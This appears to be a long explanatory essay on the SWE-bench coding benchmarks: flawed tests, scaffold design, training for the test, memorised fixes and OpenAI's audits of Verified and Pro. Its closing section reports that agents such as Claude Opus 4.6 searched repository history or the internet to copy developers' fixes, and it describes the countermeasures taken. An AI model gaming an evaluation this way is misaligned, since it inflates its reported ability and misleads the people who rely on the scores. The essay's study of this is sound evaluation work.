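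SWE-bench Lite's filters remove vague reports and sprawling fixes, which makes it hard to believe the SWE-bench website's claim that Lite preserves the original's range of difficulty. In August 2024 the best agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Different agents may have held the two records, but a gap that large suggests that Lite is a good deal easier, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the other.

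More embarrassingly, the same patch could pass on one computer and fail on another. The original scoring software used conda, which installs chosen versions of packages but leaves the rest of the machine as it is. Yang told Snorkel AI that this became "kind of a nightmare for reproducibility" and took the blame. Jimenez had suggested Docker, but Yang had thought the downloads were too big, even though his own InterCode ran in Docker containers.

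The team fixed some of the faults in April 2024 by specifying package versions. In June it switched to Docker, with a separate container for every task. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) reports that the gold patch, the developers' own fix, now passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks and on all 300 in Lite. Yang had been right about the size, since the new software needs about 120 gigabytes of disk space, or 2,000 to run at full speed. Scores from before the switch deserve some caution, because part of the difference between two agents' scores could come from the machines used to score them.

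OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities of the company's models, worked on the Docker version. The authors thanked Cognition for inspiring the design of that version. In August 2024, OpenAI and the Princeton researchers released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for flaws.

Two later sets cover things the original left out. Some of the original's issues contain pictures, which the first models couldn't see. In one, a user of the plotting library seaborn reported that the bars of a chart overlapped slightly, and showed this mostly with images. No model resolved any seaborn task it tried. One of the later sets, SWE-bench Multimodal, consists of issues with visual elements. The SWE-bench site listed 517 of them in October 2025 and now lists 480. Jimenez and colleagues keep the scoring of its test tasks private, so developers must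 submit their agents' patches to them.

SWE-bench Multilingual tests agents on languages other than Python, so being good at Django bugs gives an agent no special advantage. It has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, including Java, Rust, C and Ruby, according to the SWE-bench website. That averages about 33 tasks per language, which is too few for close comparisons between, say, an agent's performance in Rust and in Ruby.

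### Tests written for one fix

All these sets still get their tests from finished pull requests. A developer writes such a test to confirm that a particular fix works and to stop anyone from undoing it later. SWE-bench uses the test to judge patches from solvers who have never seen that fix. WebShop's hidden checklist came from the same product details that the worker used to write the request, and any product that met it was acceptable. In SWE-bench, the user who writes the issue and the developer who writes the test are often different people, and the test may cover things that the issue doesn't mention.

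In one Django task that Cognition examined, the new test passes only if the software prints an error message in exactly the developers' words, beginning "The value of 'filter_horizontal[0]' cannot include". A solver who had only the issue could write a good check with a clear message and still fail. The SWE-bench team guarded against part of this problem by removing tests that depend on newly invented function names. For Lite, it also removed tasks whose tests check error messages, but it kept them in the full set.

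Cognition also ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often such hidden requirements made Devin fail. It let Devin see the final tests on 100 tasks, and the success rate rose to 23%. Part of that gain must come from the tests helping Devin find the bug, so unguessable details explain at most some of it. Devin still failed the other 77 tasks, which suggests that most failures in early 2024 came from the agent's own limitations. Unfair tests matter more as agents improve, because an agent that can solve every fair task will fail only on the unfair ones.

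The tests can also be too lenient, as they would have been for the Sphinx bug if they had covered only one setting. At least half of the tasks have just one fail-to-pass test, and a developer who has a correct fix has little reason to imagine all the ways someone else might get it wrong. The team's main quality check, running the gold patch, can't detect either fault, because the developers wrote the tests to fit that patch.

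## SWE-agent: the interface between model and computer

Programmers could work entirely in a shell, a text window for typing commands and reading the output, but most use an editor such as VSCode, which flags mistakes and makes it easy to move around a large project. Yang and colleagues argued that language models also need software built around their abilities, and that tools made for people often don't suit them. For example, a person who prints a long file can ignore most of it, but a model has to process every line, which costs money and can distract it.

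SWE-agent's agent-computer interface controls which commands the model can use, how their results are formatted, and how much of the earlier conversation the model sees at each step. To design it, the Princeton researchers kept the model fixed and read its runs on a few development tasks separate from the SWE-bench test set. They changed the commands or the instructions where the agent kept getting stuck.

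### What SWE-agent adds to the shell

SWE-agent can still use ordinary shell commands, but it also has its own commands for reading, searching and editing files.

The file viewer displays at most 100 lines at a time, so that long files don't fill the model's context with irrelevant code. One SymPy file that the agent had to edit has 3,093 lines. The viewer also shows line numbers and a count of the lines above and below, and the agent can scroll or jump to a particular line.

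Searching has a similar problem, since a common word may appear hundreds of times. SWE-agent's search commands return a short list of matches. If there are more than 50, they return only a message suggesting a more specific search.

Editing was the hardest part. In a plain shell, the agent can rewrite an entire file to change a few lines, or use a short editing command that is easy to get wrong and prints nothing when it works. SWE-agent's edit command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then displays the result. It also runs a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. If the linter finds an error, such as bad indentation or an undefined name, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the attempted version and the original.

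This check can hinder the model. In pvlib, a library for modelling solar power, the model deleted an input from the top of a function while the code further down still used it. The linter rejected the edit. If the model meant to remove the remaining uses next, it had to remove them first or make all the changes in one edit.

The last part is the trimmed history. At each step the model receives its earlier thoughts and commands, but only the five most recent results in full. SWE-agent shortens each older result to a single line, which also stops the model from relying on an outdated view of a file it has since changed.

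### A rounding bug

SWE-agent uses the same loop as ReAct, generating a thought and a command at every step. Its prompt includes a successful run on a development task as a demonstration. The task comes from marshmallow, a Python library that converts data between formats, and involves a rounding error that produced 344 instead of 345.

In the demonstration, the agent has a short script, `reproduce.py`, that triggers the bug. It edits marshmallow's code to round the number properly, then writes that it would be prudent to rerun the script before submitting. The script now prints 345. The agent deletes the script, which is no longer needed. A shell normally prints nothing after a deletion, so SWE-agent adds a message saying that the command ran successfully without output. The agent concludes that the deletion worked and submits its patch.

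Most of the successful runs on the benchmark looked much like this. The agent most often started by creating a script, filling it in and running it, and from the fifth turn onwards it mostly edited code and ran it. The median successful run took 12 turns. This routine came partly from the prompt, which told the model to reproduce the bug first and to rerun the script after the fix. The prompt also warned that a command that had failed once would fail again unless the agent changed it.

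### What each part was worth

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 12.47%. With Claude 3 Opus it resolved 10.46%. The best result without an agent at the time was 3.79%.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent reportedly cost an average of $1.59 per solved task. Unsuccessful runs averaged $2.52, so the average across all runs was higher. The researchers stopped any run at $4.

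To test whether the interface improved the results, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a plain shell, in a set-up adapted from InterCode, and ran it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. SWE-agent, using the same model, resolved 18.0% of them. The gain of 10.7 percentage points claimed in the paper's introduction is over a shell agent that had no demonstration and scored 7.3%. With a demonstration, the shell agent scored 11.0%, so the fairer figure is seven points, which is still a large gain.

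The researchers also removed or altered one part at a time, an experiment known as an ablation:

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
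| Full history | 15.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |

Six runs of the complete agent all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so even the smaller drops are probably not just chance. The edit command matters most, since without it the agent does slightly worse than the plain shell with a demonstration, even though it still has the viewer and search commands.

The one-by-one search is the best evidence that tools designed for people don't suit models. It imitates the search in ordinary editors, where the user steps from one match to the next. People stop when they have seen enough, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context. It would have done better with no special search tool.

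Agents still had trouble editing files, even with a well-designed interface. The linter rejected at least one edit in just over half of the runs on the full benchmark. An agent about to make an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it accepted, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. On Lite, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks, and about half of the unsolved tasks had a fix that was wrong or too narrow. GPT-4o assigned these categories, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a sample.

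### Agentless

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model should choose its own steps. They argued that models of the time used tools clumsily and were bad at noticing their own mistakes, so one mistake could spoil the steps that followed. Their system uses a fixed sequence of steps instead.

The model reads the repository's file names and picks files that may contain the bug, and a separate text search adds more. The model then reads only an outline of those files, with the names of their functions and classes, narrows the search to particular places in the code, and writes 40 candidate patches for them. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the system picks one. A program then discards patches that do badly on the project's existing tests or on the new one, and submits the most common of the remaining patches.

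With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Each solved task therefore cost about $2.20 with Agentless and almost $14 with SWE-agent. Agentless also beat every other open-source system in the comparison, though several commercial products scored higher, the best of which resolved 43%.

This result reflected badly on agents, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the agent loop. Agentless wrote 40 patches per task and chose one, while SWE-agent had a single run. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 32.7% of the Lite tasks in at least one of Yang and colleagues' six runs, almost double its average for a single run. However, Agentless had to choose its patch without the hidden tests, and its own tests were only moderately reliable. It wrote a test that reproduced the reported problem for 213 of the 300 tasks, but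 the developers' fixes passed only 94 of those tests.

Agentless is also weaker evidence against interface design than against agent loops, because its designers made the same kinds of decisions as Yang and colleagues. They had the model see file names first, then outlines, then short stretches of code, and write edits in a simple search-and-replace format.

Agentless's advantage over agents didn't last. On Lite with GPT-4o, it was ten points ahead of OpenHands, another open-source agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands led by 41.7% to 40.7%, according to leaderboard results collected in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). A fixed sequence of steps helps a model that makes poor decisions but can limit a model that makes good ones.

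Other work on GPT-4o suggests that the choice of scaffold affects which bugs a model can fix. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on Lite. The best solved 147 issues, but the five together solved 184, and the paper treats the extra 37 as fixable by improving the scaffold. Some may be, but part of the 37 could come from having five tries, since SWE-agent's six runs with the same scaffold also solved far more tasks together than any single run did.

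### A hundred lines of Python

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, which has almost none of SWE-agent's special interface. It runs a loop in which the model writes a shell command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the end of an untrimmed history. The code for this loop is about 100 lines of Python, but Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines.

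With Claude Sonnet 4, *mini-swe-agent* resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks. More elaborate agents resolved about 70%. The team's explanation is that SWE-agent was built to work around "tons of silly behavior" from early models, which repeated commands that had just failed, got the spacing wrong in edits, and acted as if a command with no output had never run. AI companies then spent heavily on training models to act as agents. According to SWE-bench's page for *mini-swe-agent*, much of the 2024 emphasis on tools and special interfaces "is not needed at all to build a useful agent". SWE-bench now recommends the small agent by default and SWE-agent for experimenting with tools or ways of handling the history.

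SWE-agent's developers may have slightly overstated the case in saying that their invention had become mostly unnecessary. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 72.4% with a version of SWE-agent that had editing tools. That 7.5-point gap is slightly larger than the seven points that separated SWE-agent from the plain shell in 2024, though it is smaller relative to the starting score, which was much higher. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, scored 74.2% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own scaffold.

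Those results come from different teams with different settings. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran a more careful test. They kept the loop, the planning and the handling of the history the same, and gave each model either a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files or only a shell. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, where the numbers in the Nemotron names are billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size:

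| Model | Full tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128B) | 68.6% | 45.4% |

Results from the three Nemotron models fit the view that interface design mattered mainly for weaker models. The smallest did much worse without the tools, while the largest did better without them and cost about half as much to run, because it could combine several operations into one shell command.

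Mistral doesn't fit, because it was the best model in the table with tools but lost a third of its successes without them. It never edited a file in 32.8% of its shell-only runs, compared with 1.2% of its runs with tools. Fan and colleagues attribute the smallest Nemotron's trouble to habits from training, since it often called tools that weren't there, and something similar may explain Mistral's results. The interface probably matters less for a model that learned to use a shell in training, and a model's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it did.

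*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models on 642 repaired tasks from a successor to SWE-bench, running each model with mini-SWE-agent and with two scaffolds that have more tools. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%, which left little room for any scaffold to help. Inkling's scores varied more, but the extra tools didn't clearly help. It scored 89.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% and 91.6% with the other two. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and half as many with one of the other scaffolds.

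The original claim holds for the models it was tested on, since GPT-4 Turbo did need a special interface. By 2026 the best models could fix most benchmark bugs with just a shell, and better tools mainly offered savings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the code of eleven coding agents, describes a similar pattern in which a few basic tools bring most of the gain and further work improves safety and convenience more than success rate.

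### Why the ranking fixes the scaffold

The main SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system, whether it runs a simple loop or makes many attempts and reviews them. That is fine for finding out which product fixes the most bugs, but it makes the models themselves hard to compare.

The "bash only" ranking, named after a common shell, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 Verified tasks. It is now the default view of Verified on the project's site. The SWE-bench team uses the same configuration for all models and says it doesn't tune that configuration for higher scores. The ranking also allows cost comparisons. The team found that GPT-5 matched Claude Sonnet 4 at a lower cost, and that GPT-5-mini scored only about five points lower at a far lower cost. Willison values the ranking because its results don't come from the companies that make the models.

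Even the mini-SWE-agent scaffold isn't completely fixed. Version 1 read commands from ordinary text, while version 2 uses the models' built-in tool calling, and the maintainers warn that scores from the two may not be comparable.

A fixed scaffold also favors some models over others. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Mistral was slightly ahead of the largest Nemotron when both had tools and 24 points behind when both had only a shell. A shell-only ranking is therefore seriously limited as a measure of the most a model can do, because the same model may fix bugs much better with tools that suit it.

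### SWE-smith and training for the test

Researchers can measure coding agents with SWE-bench, but training an agent requires many more tasks. In 2025 most of the best agents relied on closed commercial models, and the SWE-bench team wanted open models to catch up. SWE-smith, which Yang built with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, produces training tasks in bulk.

SWE-smith creates bugs by breaking software that already works, whereas SWE-bench starts with a bug that somebody fixed, which requires getting the old software running. A language model may rewrite a function badly or undo an old pull request, or a program may make a mechanical change, such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. SWE-smith can also combine several bugs. It then runs the project's tests and keeps the change only if a test that used to pass now fails. A language model writes a bug report for the change.

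This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's work. The team then ran SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8,686 of the tasks and used 5,016 of its successful runs to train an open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. The trained model resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, then the record for an open model, up from 6.8% before training.

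Researchers disagree about whether training on invented bugs works as well as training on real ones. In a small comparison by the SWE-smith team, training on reversed pull requests gave a score of 9.2% and training on mechanical changes gave 8.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that SWE-smith's data worked slightly worse than a much smaller set of real tasks. The paper's own model, trained on real tasks, scored 64.0% compared with SWE-smith's 40.2%, but the comparison is uneven because it started from a different base model that already scored 22.0%.

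The same team built the test and supplied ways to train for it, which is an obvious worry. They took the most important precaution by excluding all 12 SWE-bench repositories from the 128 used for training, so the model couldn't simply learn the answers. But it did learn the form of the test, because the training tasks were Python bugs with a written report and tests to pass, and the model practised on them in the same scaffold the team later used to evaluate it.

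*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested whether the skill carried over to a different task, writing missing functions in Django. Inside an agent scaffold, the SWE-smith models beat models without that training. Without the scaffold, the 32B model did no better than the model it was built from. On this evidence, SWE-smith mostly taught the model to work as an agent, which is a real skill but not the same as programming better in general. The SWE-agent team seems aware of the risk, since it recommends mini-SWE-agent to people training models who don't want to "overfit to a specific agent scaffold".

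SWE-smith's developers also showed how a model can specialise in one project. They gave their 32B model 700 further training runs on SymPy, using a version of the code from before the test tasks. Its score on 22 SymPy tasks from Verified rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, or about two more tasks, with a slight loss elsewhere. This would be a sensible use of the tool for a company that maintains one large program. But SymPy and Django together supply more than half of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, and the method is public. A developer could therefore train a model on those two projects, without using any test answers, and get a score that overstates how well the model would do on other projects.

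## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: adoption, audits and withdrawal

In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench to check how well its models could work without supervision, and found that some of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, a scikit-learn user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing their fix. Tasks like this make models look less capable than they are, which is a serious problem for a company that wants early warning of risky abilities.

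### Choosing 500 tasks

To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 developers who knew Python. The developers checked 1,699 tasks randomly selected from SWE-bench's 2,294. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled.

Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: an issue too vague to work from, and fail-to-pass tests that might reject valid fixes. A task was removed if any developer rated either fault 2 or 3. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for potentially unfair tests. Together with a few other faults, these led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict.

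About 540 tasks remained, and the team kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The team included as many long tasks as it could, but there were few. Reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o with Agentless resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the full benchmark. Part of the rise came from Verified's smaller share of long tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the reviewers removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

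Verified soon became the coding score that AI companies put in their launch announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the score spread from there to the trade press, sales presentations and companies' decisions about which tools to buy. OpenAI had warned from the start that models had probably seen the repositories in training.

### The February 2026 audit

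By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

The company ran o3, one of its older reasoning models, 64 times on the benchmark, then audited the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

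The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these (35.5% of the 138), the tests rejected working fixes because of details such as a function's name. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features not mentioned in the issue. The remaining seven had other faults.

pylint-4551 is an example of a test that is too strict. Pylint is a program that checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about whether a value is, say, text or a number. The developers' fix includes a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent's patch has no function with that name, the test file can't even load, however good the diagrams are. The SWE-bench team had tried to discard tasks whose tests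 depend on newly invented names, and three developers had then reviewed this one, so it slipped through twice.

sympy-18199 has tests that go beyond the issue. It concerns a SymPy function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, meaning that it looks for every x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user pointed out that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The agent sees only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing zero correctly and then fail the task.

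The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to Verified as a whole. Models tend to fail broken tasks, so a set of difficult tasks will contain more of them. Similarly, when the team behind Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, looked for the hardest tasks in more than 30 benchmarks, it rejected about a third of those tasks as broken.

Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all fine, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of Verified. That is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated in its own review. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

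### Fixes that models remembered

OpenAI also found that models had prior knowledge of some of the answers. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1.

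The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of the task. A separate model judged how much new information about the task its responses contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

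All three models could reproduce material from some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's ID, generated a Django fix that stops usernames from ending in a line break. GPT-5.2, given another Django task's ID and part of its title, supplied the exact condition the developers had added. Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of an Astropy file word for word, along with the comment above them.

The Astropy example is weaker than it looks because the gold patch only deletes code, and Opus quoted the deleted lines, which any agent working on the task can read in the repository. The example shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but reciting those lines would hardly have helped it pass. The two Django examples are more serious because they include code that didn't exist before the fix.

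OpenAI concluded that rising scores on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This may be true, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. OpenAI gives a few striking examples of models reciting tasks but doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so nobody can work out how much memorization raised the scores.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticises Anthropic for not saying which problems it had flagged. The lead could also hold even if memorisation inflated both models' scores.

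### The 84% ceiling

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same. Anthropic continued. R&D World (2026) collected these results in June from the two companies' own publications:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
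| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% |

If 82 of the 500 Verified tasks are unfair, an agent that solved every fair task and no others would score 83.6%. Every Claude model in the table did better. Mythos 5 passed about 478 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, asked whether the audit was unrepresentative or Anthropic was getting its scores "through some shady means".

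There are more innocent explanations. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the difficult ones don't cast doubt on a high score. o3 may have solved some of them occasionally, since OpenAI picked the tasks that it didn't solve consistently. A model that has learned a project's naming conventions may choose the same function name as its developers. It may also find and fix the neighbouring bugs when it reads the SymPy function.

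Still, 60 out of 82 seems too many to explain by lucky guesses alone. Models could recite some of the fixes, so memory probably accounts for part of the excess, and engineers may have been too quick to call some of the other tasks unfair. Either way, a rise from 40% to 80% on Verified means a model has become much better at fixing bugs, but a rise from 90% to 93% is little evidence of improvement.

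Scores near the top also depend on small details of the set-up, such as which tasks are run. Epoch runs only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score by only a tenth of a point. But a few omissions could matter more for a model as good as Mythos 5, which failed only about 22 tasks.

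Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, answered OpenAI in the same Hacker News discussion in April 2026. He congratulated Anthropic on scoring 93.9% and called Verified "saturated", but said that models with lower scores still had room to improve. He argued that all benchmarks eventually stop being useful and said his team was already working on new ones. Another commenter objected that OpenAI's complaint was about wrong tests and memorised answers. That objection seems right, because a benchmark with those faults would have been misleading even if the best score had been 60%.

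### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, had released it in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Every fix in Pro changes at least ten lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files, whereas a third of Verified's tasks need a change of only one or two lines. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so a model can't do well just by being good at a single repository such as Django.

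Scale tried to prevent memorisation in two ways. It bought proprietary code from 18 start-ups and keeps the 276 tasks based on it private. The other tasks come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage companies from training commercial models on this code. It published 731 of the open-source tasks and held back 858 to check later for overfitting. Most quoted scores are for the 731 public tasks.

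The licences offer weak protection because the code is as easy to download as any other. One of the benchmark's authors called them "a best attempt at decontamination" on Hacker News and said that only the private set was truly clean. In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI wrote beside the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

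Models do worse on the private set. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, also lists a drop for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, from 61.5% to 51.5%. The models may remember some of the public code, or the start-ups' code may be harder to work with.

Scale also tried to solve the problem of unfair tests. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check, along with the names of any functions or classes that the tests call. In one task, an agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details on Google Books. The requirements name the new function `stage_from_google_books` and specify when the software should use it.

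To measure the effect of these additions, Deng and colleagues removed them and gave the models only the issue. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, a loss of about two thirds for each. Some of the new failures were probably working solutions that used the wrong names. The additions make the test fairer but less like ordinary programming, which doesn't come with a list of everything the finished code must do.

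### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI notes that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal in that time, but part of the rise comes from a change in budget.

GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at a medium setting, in runs limited to 50 turns or $2. In October 2025, Scale AI published new results without the cost limit, and the scores were much higher. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5 at its high setting from 25.9% to 41.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score at that point, 43.6%.

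The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. AI companies usually test their models in their own scaffolds, which can greatly affect scores. The best result on Scale's ranking, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, is Muse Spark 1.1's 61.5%, but the ranking doesn't include Mythos 5. An increase from about 44% to 80% is a fairer estimate of the progress, though it still compares results from different scaffolds.

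### The July 2026 audit

In July 2026 OpenAI examined Pro in much the same way as Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and considered 249 broken (34.1%).

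Scale's requirements should have prevented many of the faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. Morph describes a task from Navidrome, a music server, where the requirements specify that a function must return an empty value but the test requires the value "1". An agent that follows the instructions fails the test, which the developers' own fix passes because it departs from those instructions.

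OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months and didn't name another replacement. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since its GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best models on Pro. As Ganhotra points out, it also published only totals, without listing the tasks it considered broken. The 30% figure therefore can't be checked in detail. But the examples are easy to verify, and Terminal-Bench's reviewers independently rejected a Pro task because its tests required exact wording that the instructions never gave.

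### Scoring 80% when 30% is broken

A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests barely checked the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix could pass.

A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The table shows how many of these must have been broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one:

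| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that weak tests can't explain | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests could therefore account for more than half of the excess. The other 26 to 36 passes must have another explanation, such as memorized solutions, good guesses or mistakes in the audit. More passes are left unexplained at higher scores. Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, which leaves about 100 unexplained by the same calculation.

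Weak tests are harder to find than overly strict ones because somebody usually looks into it when good code fails, but few people investigate a pass. This may be why developers in the 2024 review of Verified were asked to rate whether tests rejected valid fixes, while mentioning tests that were too easy was optional. OpenAI's two reviews of Pro also differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did.

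Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated the error rates of SWE-bench Pro's tests in May 2026. According to Morph, it found that the tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. Errors at those rates would lower any reasonably good model's score more than they would raise it.

### Answers in the repository's history

Agents could also pass by copying the developers' fix instead of solving the task. Pro's containers came with each repository's full history, including changes made after the task's starting point, so an agent with a shell could search it for the fix. Developers routinely consult a project's history too, but it doesn't yet contain the fix for a new bug.

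Cognition spotted this danger in 2024 and deleted the later history before testing Devin. But Morph cites a March 2026 report in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, exploited the history on 21% of 100 Pro tasks. Datacurve found such copying in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and none in runs from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Scale hasn't confirmed these figures.

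The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, saw agents do the same thing when it tested models on Pro, and some also searched the internet for the corrected code. To fix this, CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it now gives the agent a fresh repository with a single entry in its history, restores the original history only when the tests run, and blocks access to GitHub. It warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test.

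Closing the leak doesn't necessarily lower scores much. After the repairs, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, three points below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. CAIS measured Opus 4.6 at 56.7%, higher than Anthropic's figure of 53.4%. But these comparisons don't show how much copying helped, because the companies may also have closed the leak in their own tests.

Other testers have made similar repairs. Epoch deletes the later history from Verified's tasks and blocks network access. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes altering Pro's official containers so that agents couldn't read the answers. A score on either benchmark is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether that history was available to agents.

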